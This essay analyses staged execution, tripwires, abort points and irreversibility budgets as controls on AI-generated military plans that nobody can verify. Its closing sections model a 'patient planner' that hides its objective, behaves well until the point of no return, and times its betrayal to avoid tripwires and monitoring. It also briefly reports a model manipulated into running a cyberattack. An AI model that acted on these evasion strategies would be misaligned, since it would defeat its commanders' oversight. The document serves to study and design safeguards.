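# Staged execution, tripwires and abort points for AI military plans that cannot be verified

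## What makes an AI military plan unverifiable, and what it means to stage it

Staged execution means carrying out a plan in parts, reviewing it after each part, and stopping it entirely if conditions agreed beforehand are met. Armed forces have long worked this way. Now that AI systems are beginning to propose military plans, staging might also let a commander act on a plan that nobody on the staff can vouch for. A plan is *unverifiable* if the people who must approve it cannot establish, by examining it, whether it is sound or what purpose it serves.

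An invented case makes the problem concrete. A hostile state has closed a strait with mines and with missile batteries along the northern shore, and a coalition has orders to reopen it. The coalition's staff has prepared a course of action, the military term for one candidate plan put before a commander. It would take about six weeks and probably cost several ships. An AI planning system recommends a different course of action, which in simulation opens the strait in nine days with few losses. It has five stages, four of preparation and a final strike:

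1. Surveillance aircraft and underwater drones map the mines and the batteries.
2. Tankers, munitions and strike aircraft move to two bases within range. Three frigates join them from a distant port, where they have been guarding merchant ships.
3. Cyber units gain hidden access to the network that links the shore radars to the batteries, and leave that access dormant.
4. Minesweepers clear a narrow lane under escort, inside the range of the batteries.
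5. Within ninety minutes, aircraft and missiles destroy the batteries, their command posts and a relay station 200 kilometres inland.

The staff can follow most of this, but nobody can say why the frigates have to come from that port or what the relay station has to do with the strait. When the staff removes either element and reruns the simulation, the plan does worse. The system gives plausible reasons when asked, but no one can confirm that they are the reasons the plan works.

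### Why reading the plan does not settle the matter

A competent staff reading the plan can check ranges, fuel, whether two units need the same runway at the same hour, and whether the targets are lawful. But it cannot check the forecast the plan depends on, for instance that the battery crews will react to the minesweepers in stage 4 in the way stage 5 requires.

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, lists the usual grounds for trusting an AI system: the quality and origin of the data, validation, calibration (whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right) and performance across different settings. Pfaff finds that these indicators work tolerably well for systems that describe the present but are "least helpful" for plans, predictions and assessments of enemy intent, whose truth nobody can know in advance. According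 to the longer monograph behind the commentary, *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), an operator can check the sensor data when a system labels an object as a tank, but has nothing yet to check a proposed course of action against.

The outcome is also limited evidence of whether a plan was good. Pfaff points out that the best available plan may fail and that a plan based on spurious correlations may succeed. If the strait reopens on the ninth day, the relay station may have mattered, or the enemy government may have backed down for other reasons. Pfaff borrows a distinction from John Kay and Mervyn King's book *Radical Uncertainty* between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data and computing power help to find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. Pfaff counts predicting enemy intent and future courses of action among the mysteries.

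According to Pfaff, when nobody can compare an output with an underlying reality, trust rests almost entirely on how closely the output matches what people already know. That experience is an especially poor guide to the strait plan, which is attractive because it differs from anything the staff would have devised. The more the plan improves on the staff's own ideas, the less their experience can support it. A staff that insists on familiarity will approve only plans it could have written itself and lose whatever advantage the system offered.

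Simulation helps somewhat, though less than the figure of nine days suggests. It tests the plan against a model of the enemy, and a system that searches a great many variants for the highest score will find those that exploit mistakes in the model as well as those that would really work. The frigates may improve the score because of something true about the region or because of a flaw in the software. The staff cannot tell which from the rerun, which showed only that the plan did worse without the frigates.

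Human plans cannot be proven to succeed in advance either, and the enemy's intentions are just as uncertain. But a commander can ask a human planner why the frigates must move, question the weak points of the answer, and weigh it against years of shared training and the planner's record. With many AI systems, as Pfaff notes, the recommendation may be plausible while users cannot access the reasoning behind it. This is a difference of degree, and better tools for inspecting AI systems could narrow it.

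### A mistaken plan and a plan with another purpose

Pfaff's argument is about error. A commander looking at the strait plan also has reason to worry that it may serve a *hidden objective*, a goal that the planning system pursues but that its users did not give it and do not know about. Such a goal might come from training that rewarded something slightly different from what the developers intended, or from an enemy who had tampered with the system.

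A mistaken plan and a plan with a hidden objective could contain the same order to move the frigates, but the two problems are very different. If the plan is mistaken, perhaps because the system picked up a pattern from old exercises in which ships from that port happened to do well, moving them wastes fuel. If the plan has a hidden objective, the purpose of the move may be to leave the port empty.

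Evidence affects the doubt about error and the doubt about a hidden objective differently. Nothing steers an honest mistake away from the places people check, so it will often show up as a gap between what the plan predicted and what happened. More testing and a second system built by other people both help guard against it. If the strait reopens on time with few losses, the doubt about error no longer matters much in practice, even if nobody learns why the plan worked. None of this applies to a hidden objective, because the plan could reopen the strait exactly as promised and also serve that objective. Success would therefore not be reassuring, and a run of successful early stages might mean only that the harm comes later.

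### The vocabulary of staging

A *stage* is a part of a plan that the force carries out and the commander reviews before anyone authorises the next part. The review is a *checkpoint*. The strait plan has four checkpoints. At the one between stages 2 and 3, the commander would want to know whether the enemy responded to the arriving aircraft as predicted, whether anything has happened at the port the frigates left, and whether the system's requests have changed.

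A *tripwire* is a condition, fixed in advance, that halts the plan when someone observes it. It can fire during a stage or between stages, and it is meant to leave little to argue about at the time. The coalition might agree to halt if the dormant access turns up in a network unconnected with the radars, if the system requests forces that the plan did not list, or if the batteries begin to disperse before stage 4. Some of these could happen for innocent reasons. A *false alarm* is a tripwire that fires on a plan with no hidden objective. The halt may still be useful if the plan was mistaken, but otherwise the coalition has needlessly lost days, and possibly the operation.

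Halting a plan is useful only while the consequences of stopping are acceptable. An *abort point* is a moment when the commander can still call off the plan at a known and acceptable *abort cost*. The abort cost is whatever is lost by stopping, including forces left exposed and intentions revealed. In the strait plan, the abort cost after stage 1 is mostly flying hours. After stage 2, the enemy has watched strike aircraft arrive and can draw conclusions. After stage 3, the coalition must either leave its access in the radar network, where the enemy may find it, or remove it and risk showing that it was there.

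The *point of no return* is the moment after which calling off the plan is impossible or worse than continuing. It may well come before the first missile launch at the start of stage 5, where most people would put it. Once the minesweepers are halfway down the lane and within range of the batteries, turning them round is slow and dangerous, and the strike that would protect them comes next in the plan. At a checkpoint after stage 4, the commander could then get information but have little left to decide. A staff that cannot explain the plan may also misjudge where this point lies, because it does not know which early steps the later ones depend on.

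Stages can be based on a plan's effects rather than on the operation's schedule. An irreversibility budget, for example, caps the total irreversible effect a system may cause before a human must authorise more.

### What military planning already provides

Little of this is new to military planners. The main American text is Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*. The latest edition that outsiders can confirm is from December 2020, according to the Simons Center's *Joint Publication 5-0 updated*. A later one may exist, since viewing the full list of publications in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* requires an access card. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* describes planning that integrates "timelines, decision points, and authorities" across the regional and functional commands. The superseded 2017 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning*,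 already treated contingency plans as branches and sequels to campaign plans.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), which took effect in June, is the best public source for exact definitions. It divides an operation into phases, and the start of one phase may depend on the success of the previous one. A branch is an option within a phase, prepared for an opportunity or reversal that the planners anticipated (the "what if?" question). A sequel is an option for what follows, based on the likely outcome of the current phase (the "what's next?" question). A decision point is an event in time or space that the planners expect to require a decision from the commander.

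NATO also recommends a decision support matrix, which lists the earliest and latest time for each decision and the information the commander will need. In NATO's example, the staff recommends moving to an alternate supply base if the threat of a ground attack has degraded the main base for more than two weeks, the alternate base is ready, the host country can guard it, and the commander has the authority to move. A tripwire could be written the same way, except that meeting the conditions would halt the plan.

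The resemblance is close enough that a commander could stage the strait plan using existing procedures. But branches and sequels are designed to help the force reach its original objective when the enemy does something unexpected, not to deal with a plan that is itself suspect. NATO sequences and phases operations primarily to maintain continuity and tempo and to avoid unnecessary pauses. A pause lets a force recover before it exhausts itself, but according to the doctrine, the enemy can use the same days to rest and reinforce, perhaps to greater advantage. Commanders do stop for other reasons, including legal duties to call off an attack, but the scheme has no separate provision for pausing because they distrust the planner.

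In NATO's procedure, the planning group that designs the operation also draws up the matrix of decision points. If an AI system designs the strait operation and also proposes the conditions for halting it, the conditions may contain the same errors as the plan. To avoid this, the coalition's staff would have to write the tripwires itself, even though it does not fully understand the plan.

### How far AI planning has come

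The best public evidence comes from a series of US Air Force trials in 2025 called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In DASH-2, planners received a list of targets and a fixed stock of aircraft and munitions, and had to plan the attack in detail. Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Not all ten would have worked. Major General Robert Claude said the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. The developers had only two weeks to build the tools, which partly excuses the errors. Still, catching such an error takes an expert who already knows what the plan should have contained, and the strait plan has the same problem on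 a larger scale.

At DASH-3, held in Las Vegas that September, six company teams and one in-house Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators on problems such as long-range strikes and moving aircraft to new bases. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, that 97% of the best system's courses of action were viable and tactically valid. The human planners typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

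Several things make the gap less impressive than it looks. The Air Force both ran the programme and judged which plans were viable. The comparison is between the best of several tools and human options in general. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, put the participants under time pressure, and used unclassified approximations of their usual data. The company behind the best tool had reworked the whole briefing package, both spreadsheets and narrative, so that its software could process it. One operator, a lieutenant, told Henley that some of the AI outputs were "about 80% solutions", a good foundation to build on.

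Claude's example of a subtle error involved weather, which hardly featured in DASH-3. The simulation could not fully include it, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97% rating is therefore weak evidence that the developers had fixed that kind of mistake. It is also a rating of the plans, not a measure of how they fared against an opponent trying to defeat them. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's framework, and Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

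The most important limit of DASH-3 as evidence about the strait case is that evaluators could judge whether a plan was valid, which makes those plans verifiable, at least roughly. Neither the official account nor the press reports mention any test for a hidden objective.

Outside the trials, AI is already used in real operations, mostly in intelligence and targeting. Pfaff cites a 2024 Georgetown University report on the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where AI let a fire support team of 20 people do work that had taken significantly more people during the Iraq War. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, which governs how US forces decide what to fire at. The document is unclassified but the Pentagon did not publish it. Bloomberg revealed its contents in June, in a report that NDTV carried. A new chapter on the future of targeting foresees "systems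 where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current practice a human initiates them. It adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

The same document warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. So the chapter is a forecast about targeting and does not authorize a machine to run a campaign. It still matters for staging, because if an AI system starts something that nobody has approved beforehand, the job of the person monitoring it is to notice trouble and stop the action.

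No armed force is publicly known to use a superhuman campaign planner, a system that plans whole campaigns better than the best human staffs, but the public record could be incomplete. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) surveyed the field from South Korea, where two of them work in the defence establishment. They found that existing planning systems were fragmented and confined to particular domains, and that there were few public evaluations of any system covering the whole planning process. They write that military secrecy makes the maturity of such systems difficult to assess.

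## The case for staging: commit no more than the evidence supports

The coalition commander can decide on the strait plan one stage at a time. Flying the surveillance missions in stage 1 commits the coalition to very little, and what the aircraft find may make the later stages look better or worse. Supporters of staging argue that a commander should use an unverifiable plan this way, committing at each checkpoint only as much as the evidence so far supports. The core of the argument comes from economics and is more than fifty years old.

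### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Two papers from 1974 analysed irreversible decisions, such as clearing a forest. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, objected that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain outcomes as certain. They considered a landowner who could develop now or later. An owner who builds now cannot use what is later learned about the land's value in its natural state, while an owner who waits can still build. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a proposed ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

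The strait plan shows how averages can mislead. Suppose the commander thinks there is a 10% chance that the plan has a hidden objective. Success gains 100 units, carrying out a plan with a hidden objective loses 400, and refusing the plan gains or loses nothing either way. Executing the plan at once is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50 on average, which is more than the 0 from refusing. Now suppose the commander could first find out for certain whether the plan had a hidden objective, without losing or committing anything. The coalition would go ahead and gain 100 nine times in ten, and would otherwise refuse and lose nothing, for an average of 90. The difference of 40 is the *option value*, which is what the commander gains by being able to choose after learning the answer.

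Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form, which for a choice between acting and refraining is

$$E[\max(\text{act}, \text{refrain})] - \max(E[\text{act}], E[\text{refrain}])$$

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The left-hand term is the average result of picking the better option each time, once the truth is known. The right-hand term is the result of picking one option in advance because it is better on average. The difference is never negative, since someone who chooses later can always make the choice they would have made earlier. It also does not depend on any dislike of risk.

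Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to wait and see whether the price of its product rises or falls. They say this loss "must be included as part of the cost of the investment", in a passage quoted in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*. Fisher showed that their argument and the environmental one are formally equivalent. There is some evidence that people reason this way. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports a laboratory experiment that found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information later will take a less irreversible position now.

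An irreversible step can still be the right choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that immediate development can be right when its benefits are large enough, and that Arrow and Fisher had said so from the start. The same applies to the strait. The option value is 40 only because the imaginary commander learns the truth with certainty and gives up nothing to learn it, whereas a real checkpoint leaves some uncertainty and requires giving something up.

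### Learning by carrying the plan out

According to the OECD, option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, and there is no point in delaying if nothing can resolve the uncertainty. Another week of reading the strait plan would probably teach the staff nothing new, so a commander has little reason to simply wait. Anything more the staff learns will mostly come from carrying out part of the plan.

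The original papers assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish this from cases in which people learn only by acting, where the conclusions about postponement no longer hold. An oil company that wants to know whether there is oil off the California coast, for example, has to drill exploratory wells. The need to act in order to learn is a reason to do some of the work early. Under a staged plan, the coalition should therefore start rather than simply wait, beginning with the steps from which it can learn the most for the least commitment.

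The strength of this case depends on how much of the plan the coalition must carry out before it learns anything useful. Fisher and Hanemann were replying to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. If military plans were like that, stage 1 would be enough. At the other extreme, Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers cases where only an irreversible commitment provides new information, with the release of genetically modified organisms as the example. In such cases, the usual reason for holding back can disappear.

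The strait plan falls between these extremes, and where it falls depends on what the commander wants to know. By the end of stage 2, the coalition will have seen whether the enemy reacts to the new aircraft as the plan predicted, which is useful evidence about the quality of the forecast. But it may have learned nothing about whether the system has a hidden objective, particularly if the system is patient enough to behave honestly until the end.

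Some uncertainty also lies outside the plan. Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992) separates uncertainty that a firm can resolve only by working on a project, such as how much labour it will take, from uncertainty about outside matters, such as the price of materials. The two kinds affect the decision to invest very differently. Whether the cyber units can get into the radar network is of the first kind, because the coalition can find out only by trying. Whether an ally of the enemy will send more missiles is of the second kind, and the coalition may find out without moving any ships. Staging helps with the first kind, but for the second it may be better to wait before starting.

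Waiting can also do harm, however. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where damage may become irreversible while a government postpones spending to learn more. The strait presents the same problem on a smaller scale, since the enemy can lay more mines each day that a review continues.

We cannot tell from the economics how large the option value is likely to be, and the few estimates the OECD cites vary widely. In a study of Costa Rican forests, uncertainty justified more conservation, but it mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right. In a survey of only 158 people about a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing now instead of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what respondents would pay for cleaner water. The Costa Rican result suggests some caution about the strait, because badly misjudging the harm a hidden objective would do is a bigger problem for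 a commander than the number of checkpoints.

### How good the checkpoints have to be

A short calculation shows what staging has to achieve. Let p be the commander's credence (degree of belief) that the plan has a hidden objective, V the value of success and L the loss if the plan runs to the end with a hidden objective. Executing at once is worth

$$(1-p)V - pL$$

which is 50 with the figures above. Staging changes both terms:

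$$(1-p)(1-f)(1-c)V - p(1-d)L$$

Here d is the chance that the tripwires and checkpoints catch a hidden objective in time, and f is the chance that they halt a plan that has none. Staging itself uses up a share c of the plan's value, for example through lost surprise or because parts of the plan fall out of sync. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes precaution against irreversible harm as paying a premium to stay flexible while new information comes in. In this formula, the premium is c plus the good plans lost to false alarms. The formula assumes for now that the act of aborting causes no loss itself.

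Suppose the checkpoints catch half of all hidden objectives and raise a false alarm 10% of the time. The staged plan is then worth 81(1 − c) − 20, which is more than 50 only if c is below about 14%. If they catch 90%, staging is better as long as it loses less than about 33% of the plan's value. If they catch none, staging is never better, because it gives up some of the benefit and prevents none of the harm.

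The answer also depends heavily on how suspicious the commander was at the start. The table shows the largest c at which staging still beats executing at once, with V held at 100, L at 400 and the false-alarm rate at 10%.

| Credence in a hidden objective | Value of executing at once | Catches none (d = 0) | Catches half (d = 0.5) | Catches 90% (d = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90 | never | never | never |
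| 10% | 50 | never | 14% | 33% |
| 20% | 0 | never | 44% | 89% |

If the commander sees a 2% chance that the plan has a hidden objective, staging is worse than executing at once, even if the checkpoints catch every hidden objective, because false alarms on good plans lose more value than the checkpoints save. At 20%, executing at once is worth no more than refusing. Staging is most useful here because it can make it worthwhile to start a plan the commander would otherwise have to refuse. If the checkpoints catch half of hidden objectives and staging loses 10% of the plan's value, the staged plan is worth about 25.

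Aborting usually involves some loss, and even a modest loss lowers the largest acceptable c. At a credence of 10%, with half of hidden objectives caught, the coalition will halt 14% of the time: 5% because it has caught a hidden objective and 9% because of a false alarm. If the coalition loses 20 units with each halt, the largest acceptable c falls from 14% to about 10%. If it loses 50, the limit falls to about 5%. At these rates, nearly two out of three halts will stop a harmless plan, even though the rule is working as intended.

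Disagreements about staging are mostly about these four quantities. Someone who expects a patient planner will put d close to zero, whatever the staff does at the checkpoints. Someone who would rather execute the plan whole probably thinks c is large, because the plan depends on surprise or exact timing. Others accept the estimates of d and c but doubt that a force can stop halfway at a reasonable abort cost, or think that nervous staffs will constantly raise false alarms. The DASH trials measured none of the four quantities.

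The formula somewhat understates the value of staging because it leaves out ordinary mistakes. Suppose the plan also has a 20% chance of containing a mistake that would lose 100 units, and the checkpoints catch 70% of such mistakes, which nothing is trying to conceal. The chance that the plan is sound drops to 70%, and executing at once is worth only 10 units. If the checkpoints still catch half of hidden objectives and halt one sound plan in ten, staging is better than executing at once as long as c is below about 43%. Even if they never catch a hidden objective, staging is better when c is below 11%. These numbers are invented, like the others, but they show that a commander could be right to stage a plan to guard against mistakes, even with little hope of catching a hidden objective.

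### Two military proposals from 2026

Most of the checkpoints in the strait plan would be meetings of commanders and staff. Two writers have proposed building similar checkpoints into the AI systems that forces use.

US policy requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of authority in autonomous systems, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that when a system acts at machine speed, nothing guarantees that anyone exercises that judgement before the action is over. His main example is a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers got a model to carry out most of an intrusion against roughly thirty organisations by presenting it as an authorised defensive exercise. Humans stepped in at only a handful of points.

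Oktenli's answer has three parts:

- A mechanism outside the model decides whether an action has permission, so that nobody can talk the model into granting it. Ideally the mechanism relies on hardware that the AI system does not control.
- Before any high-stakes action the system waits for a fixed period, and if authorisation does not arrive, it aborts. Inaction is the default.
- The system's freedom to act depends on what the action would affect. It might gather more sensor data or change position on its own, but it would need a human's explicit approval before a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) attacked near protected civilian infrastructure.

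This approach suits an unverifiable plan because it doesn't require anyone to understand the system. Oktenli treats the system as a black box and governs only its authority to act. Oktenli also argues that such controls do not slow a force down, because a commander who cannot limit what a system may do will not be confident enough to use it where speed matters most.

This is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't fully fit the strait plan. Oktenli writes about systems that act, whereas the strait planner proposes steps and people carry out most of them. Pilots and ship captains already wait for orders. The outside mechanism would help most in stage 3, if the coalition used software that could spread through the radar network by itself. Inaction is also not always the safe default. If the commander lost contact just before stage 5, aborting the strike would leave the minesweepers in the lane,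 within range of the batteries. Oktenli reports no test of the design.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a two-part essay from the US National Defense University, similarly calls for mandatory human checkpoints at defined thresholds of escalation, with transparent outputs and decision logs that others can audit. It also warns that an AI system that ranks options and shapes courses of action can narrow what people consider before they begin to deliberate. Staff who first consider the strait using the system's five stages may find it hard to think of a sixth or to question whether the third is needed.

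The more detailed proposal is Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*. It includes an irreversibility budget for AI agents that use software tools to act. Every action gets a score between 0 and 1. Reading a database scores 0, because it changes nothing, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The system keeps a running total,

$$I_C(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \iota(a_j)$$

in which ι(aⱼ) is the score of the agent's j-th action and I_C(t) is the total after t actions. The commander sets a budget, I_B, for the mission. When the total reaches the budget, the agent has to pause until a human authorises more. It must also show the operator which actions it plans to take and how much of the budget they would use. Agents that work as a group have a collective budget too, so that many small actions by different agents cannot add up to something large without anyone's approval.

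The budget is one of six measures of human control in Sahoo's framework. Others include whether the agent changes its behaviour when corrected and how far its beliefs have drifted from the operator's. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the lowest becomes the overall *control quality score*, on the principle that control is only as good as its weakest part. The restrictions tighten as the score falls.

| Control quality score | What the agents may do |
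|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Continue the mission under routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Continue, with more frequent checkpoints and active review |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Take reversible actions only, with the budget frozen |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Protect themselves and hold position, with human authorisation for each action |
| Below 0.2 | Follow a preset safe behaviour, such as returning to base |

This has an advantage over a simple choice between continuing and aborting an unverifiable plan. A tripwire could move the force from one row to the next, so that a false alarm restricts activity for a few hours instead of ending the whole operation. In the formula, partial halts reduce both the loss from false alarms and the abort cost.

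Sahoo illustrates the framework with eight surveillance drones watching a contested river crossing. Each has a budget of 5.0, but the group's budget of 25 allows an average of only about 3.1 per drone. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target nearby, and three drones treat the target as real. The score drops from 0.92 to 0.64. At 28 minutes, the commander tells the drones to ignore the target. Two of the three comply, but the third acknowledges the order and moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls to 0.58, and all the drones are limited to reversible actions. The commander then resets the third drone's beliefs about the target, and by 45 minutes the mission is back to normal.

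Sahoo constructed this scenario and chose its numbers, so the drones' recovery is no evidence that real ones would recover. The scenario also illustrates the budget poorly, because at least 71% of the budget remains throughout and the pause rule never takes effect. The restriction at 28 minutes comes from the gap between the drones' beliefs and the commander's.

With these numbers, the pause rule might also never take effect in practice. The remaining share of the budget is one of the six measures, so once a drone has used more than 40% of its budget, the overall score falls below 0.6 and the framework freezes the rest. A drone with a budget of 5.0 could therefore use only about 2.0 unless the commander topped it up. If all eight stopped there, they would have used about 16 between them, so the group limit of 25 would not be reached either. The separate low-budget alert comes only when less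 than 30% remains, well after the freeze. Adjusting the thresholds could fix this, but the problem suggests that nobody has yet run the scheme under pressure.

Sahoo acknowledges several limits. The measures need calibration against real systems, and they might demand too much of human operators. An enemy could also attack the controls by planting anomalies that lower the score and force the drones into restricted modes. This would be a serious problem for staging in general, because it would give the enemy partial control over the false-alarm rate. In the earlier calculation, with half of hidden objectives caught, doubling that rate from 10% to 20% cuts the largest acceptable c from about 14% to under 3%. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved ranges. That would probably help, but it would also make the rules harder for the force's own staff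 to predict.

### Scoring the steps of a plan nobody understands

Because an irreversibility budget scores each action separately, it can miss harm that several actions cause together. Oktenli argues that when controls check actions one at a time, each step looks permissible, and the consequence "emerges from the sequence, not the step". Sahoo's running total deals with part of the problem, since it catches many small commitments that add up, but it takes no account of how actions interact. Suppose moving the frigates scores 0.1, because ships can sail back, and moving a squadron of patrol aircraft to the bases in stage 2 also scores 0.1. The total is 0.2 whether the ships and aircraft come from different places or both leave the same port undefended.

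The staff can already read the whole sequence of actions in the strait plan and still does not know why the frigates are in it. Showing the operator the planned sequence therefore does not help here as intended, though it would with an ordinary plan.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that the idea is poorly defined, since time runs in one direction and any loss is irreversible in some sense. The frigates can return to their port, but merchant ships will still have gone unguarded for nine days. Whether that deserves a score of 0.1 or 0.8 depends on what might happen at the port during those days. The staff would need to know the purpose of the move to judge this properly.

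In Sahoo's scheme, developers build the scores into the software, procurement agencies check them and national regulators set minimum standards for the method. All of this could happen before a mission begins, which would keep the planner from arguing for a lower score halfway through. But a general score for moving a warship cannot reflect what one port is worth in a given week. If the coalition instead let the planning system score its own steps, a system with a hidden objective could give the lowest scores to the steps that serve that objective.

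The staff's best available option is probably to score each step by what it physically does and ignore the planner's reasons. The staff does not know why the plan works, but it can see which ships leave which port, whose networks the cyber units enter and how many weapons the force fires. It can then score the frigate move as the removal of an escort from merchant ships for nine days. This limits the direct effects of a plan that nobody understands, but it does much less to limit indirect effects, such as how another government might respond when the frigates leave.

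A budget of this kind can make staging worthwhile even when the checkpoints are poor at catching hidden objectives, because it limits the damage an undetected one can do. In the formula, halving the loss L has the same effect as catching half of all hidden objectives. But the limit has to hold for as long as the harm is possible, and the strait plan ends with an almost entirely irreversible strike, for which the commander must authorise a large increase in the budget. A planner with a hidden objective could stay within every earlier limit and wait for that authorisation.

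## The case that a patient planner defeats staging

Suppose the first four stages of the strait plan go as predicted and no tripwire fires. An honest planner would produce this record, but so would a *patient planner*, a system with a hidden objective that behaves as an honest one would until it can gain the most by acting on that objective. The commander now has to decide on the strike, and may know no more about the planner's objective than on the first day.

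This objection applies to hidden objectives, not to mistakes. If it is right, the chance of catching a hidden objective in time (d in the expected-value formula) is close to zero for the planners a commander has most reason to fear.

### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the best-known version of the argument. Bostrom imagines a future in which driverless trucks and military drones cause fewer accidents as they become smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. A group of developers then tests a much more general system in a closed environment. It behaves better as its intelligence grows, so they let it out. Bostrom argues that this trend can reverse without warning. A system with goals of its own does best by cooperating while it is weak, but once it is strong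 it may do best by acting on those goals, a change Bostrom calls a *treacherous turn*.

The page *Treacherous Turn* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, describes two abilities that could bring about the change. A system may become able to take what it wants by force, or able to resist attempts to shut it down. The strait planner needs much less than either, only a plan with a point of no return.

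Bostrom also describes variants that make checkpoints harder to interpret. A system might malfunction deliberately so that engineers believe they have learned something and trust its successor more. At the strait, a staff that found and fixed a small fault in stage 2 might trust stage 5 more than if it had found nothing.

In another variant, the system never pretends. Bostrom's example is an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers until it becomes able to implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain. A military equivalent might be a planner that has learned in training to maximise the number of ships a database records as having passed the strait. Reopening the strait is the best way to raise that number until a later stage lets the planner edit the database. Even a perfect inspection of the planner's intentions during stage 1 would find no plan to deceive anyone.

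Tripwires have the same weakness as checkpoints if the planner can guess where they are. A system that works with the staff every day will probably learn what the staff check. The coalition's tripwires would catch a planner that asked for extra forces or spread its cyber access too early. A patient planner has no reason to do either before the strike, and the strike lasts only ninety minutes.

### When it pays to wait

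Economists had a formal theory of this nearly thirty years before Bostrom's book. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models how someone decides whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and whose reliability can be judged only by their actions. People become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information or performing useful services. The theory also identifies when they would gain by exploiting that reputation. A disloyal adviser therefore has good reason to be accurate on small matters and save the betrayal for a large one.

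Sobel's theory warns against trust, but it also explains why people can sensibly keep up long arrangements without a binding contract. An adviser who is building a reputation provides real services in the meantime. The strait plan, however, gives the coalition few such benefits before the strike. The map of the minefield is useful whatever happens next, but tankers at a forward base and dormant access to a radar network are worth little unless the strike follows.

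A simple condition shows when a planner would wait. Let G be what it gains by acting on its hidden objective in the last stage, g what it gains by acting in an earlier one, and q its chance of reaching the last stage if it behaves well until then. Assume for now that acting early always exposes the planner and ends the plan. Acting early is then worth g, and waiting is worth qG on average, so the planner acts early only if

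$$g > qG$$

Suppose q is 0.8 and the planner gains whatever the coalition loses, so that G is 400. The planner will wait unless an early stage offers more than 320. It is unlikely to gain that much from anything it could do while aircraft map mines or tankers change bases.

q would be about 0.8 if each of the four checkpoints had a 5% chance of ending the plan for unrelated reasons, such as a ceasefire. The planner becomes more patient as the operation goes on. During stage 4, with one checkpoint left, q is 0.95 and the planner turns down any gain below 380. The commander could make it less patient by cancelling plans at random. If each checkpoint cancelled half the plans that reached it, q would fall to about 0.06 and the planner would take any early gain above 25, but about 94% of honest plans would also be cancelled.

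The condition changes if the coalition might not notice an early betrayal. Let r be the chance that it does notice and ends the plan. A planner that acts early now gets g and keeps some chance of acting again at the end, so it acts early if

$$g > rqG$$

The threshold drops from 320 to 160 when r is one half, and when r is zero any gain is worth taking. So even a patient planner will take every early gain that nobody would recognise as a betrayal. The frigate move, which the commander approved, could be such a gain. Better monitoring would deter the planner from many small gains, but it would also give the planner more reason to wait until the end to pursue its objective.

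### What a clean record shows

The commander began with a credence of 10% that the plan has a hidden objective. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence in the light of evidence, gives the credence after a clean record as

$$P(H \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{P(\text{clean} \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(\text{clean} \mid H)\,P(H) + P(\text{clean} \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

where H stands for the plan having a hidden objective. If both kinds of planner always behave well before the last stage, the result is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. The record has changed nothing, and forty clean stages would change nothing either.

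The commander may believe that only some planners with hidden objectives are patient. Suppose half of these planners would reveal their objective during the first four stages and the other half would wait. A clean record then lowers the credence that the planner has a hidden objective from 10% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9), or about 5.3%. More stages of the same sort cannot lower it further, because the only remaining planners with hidden objectives are the patient ones.

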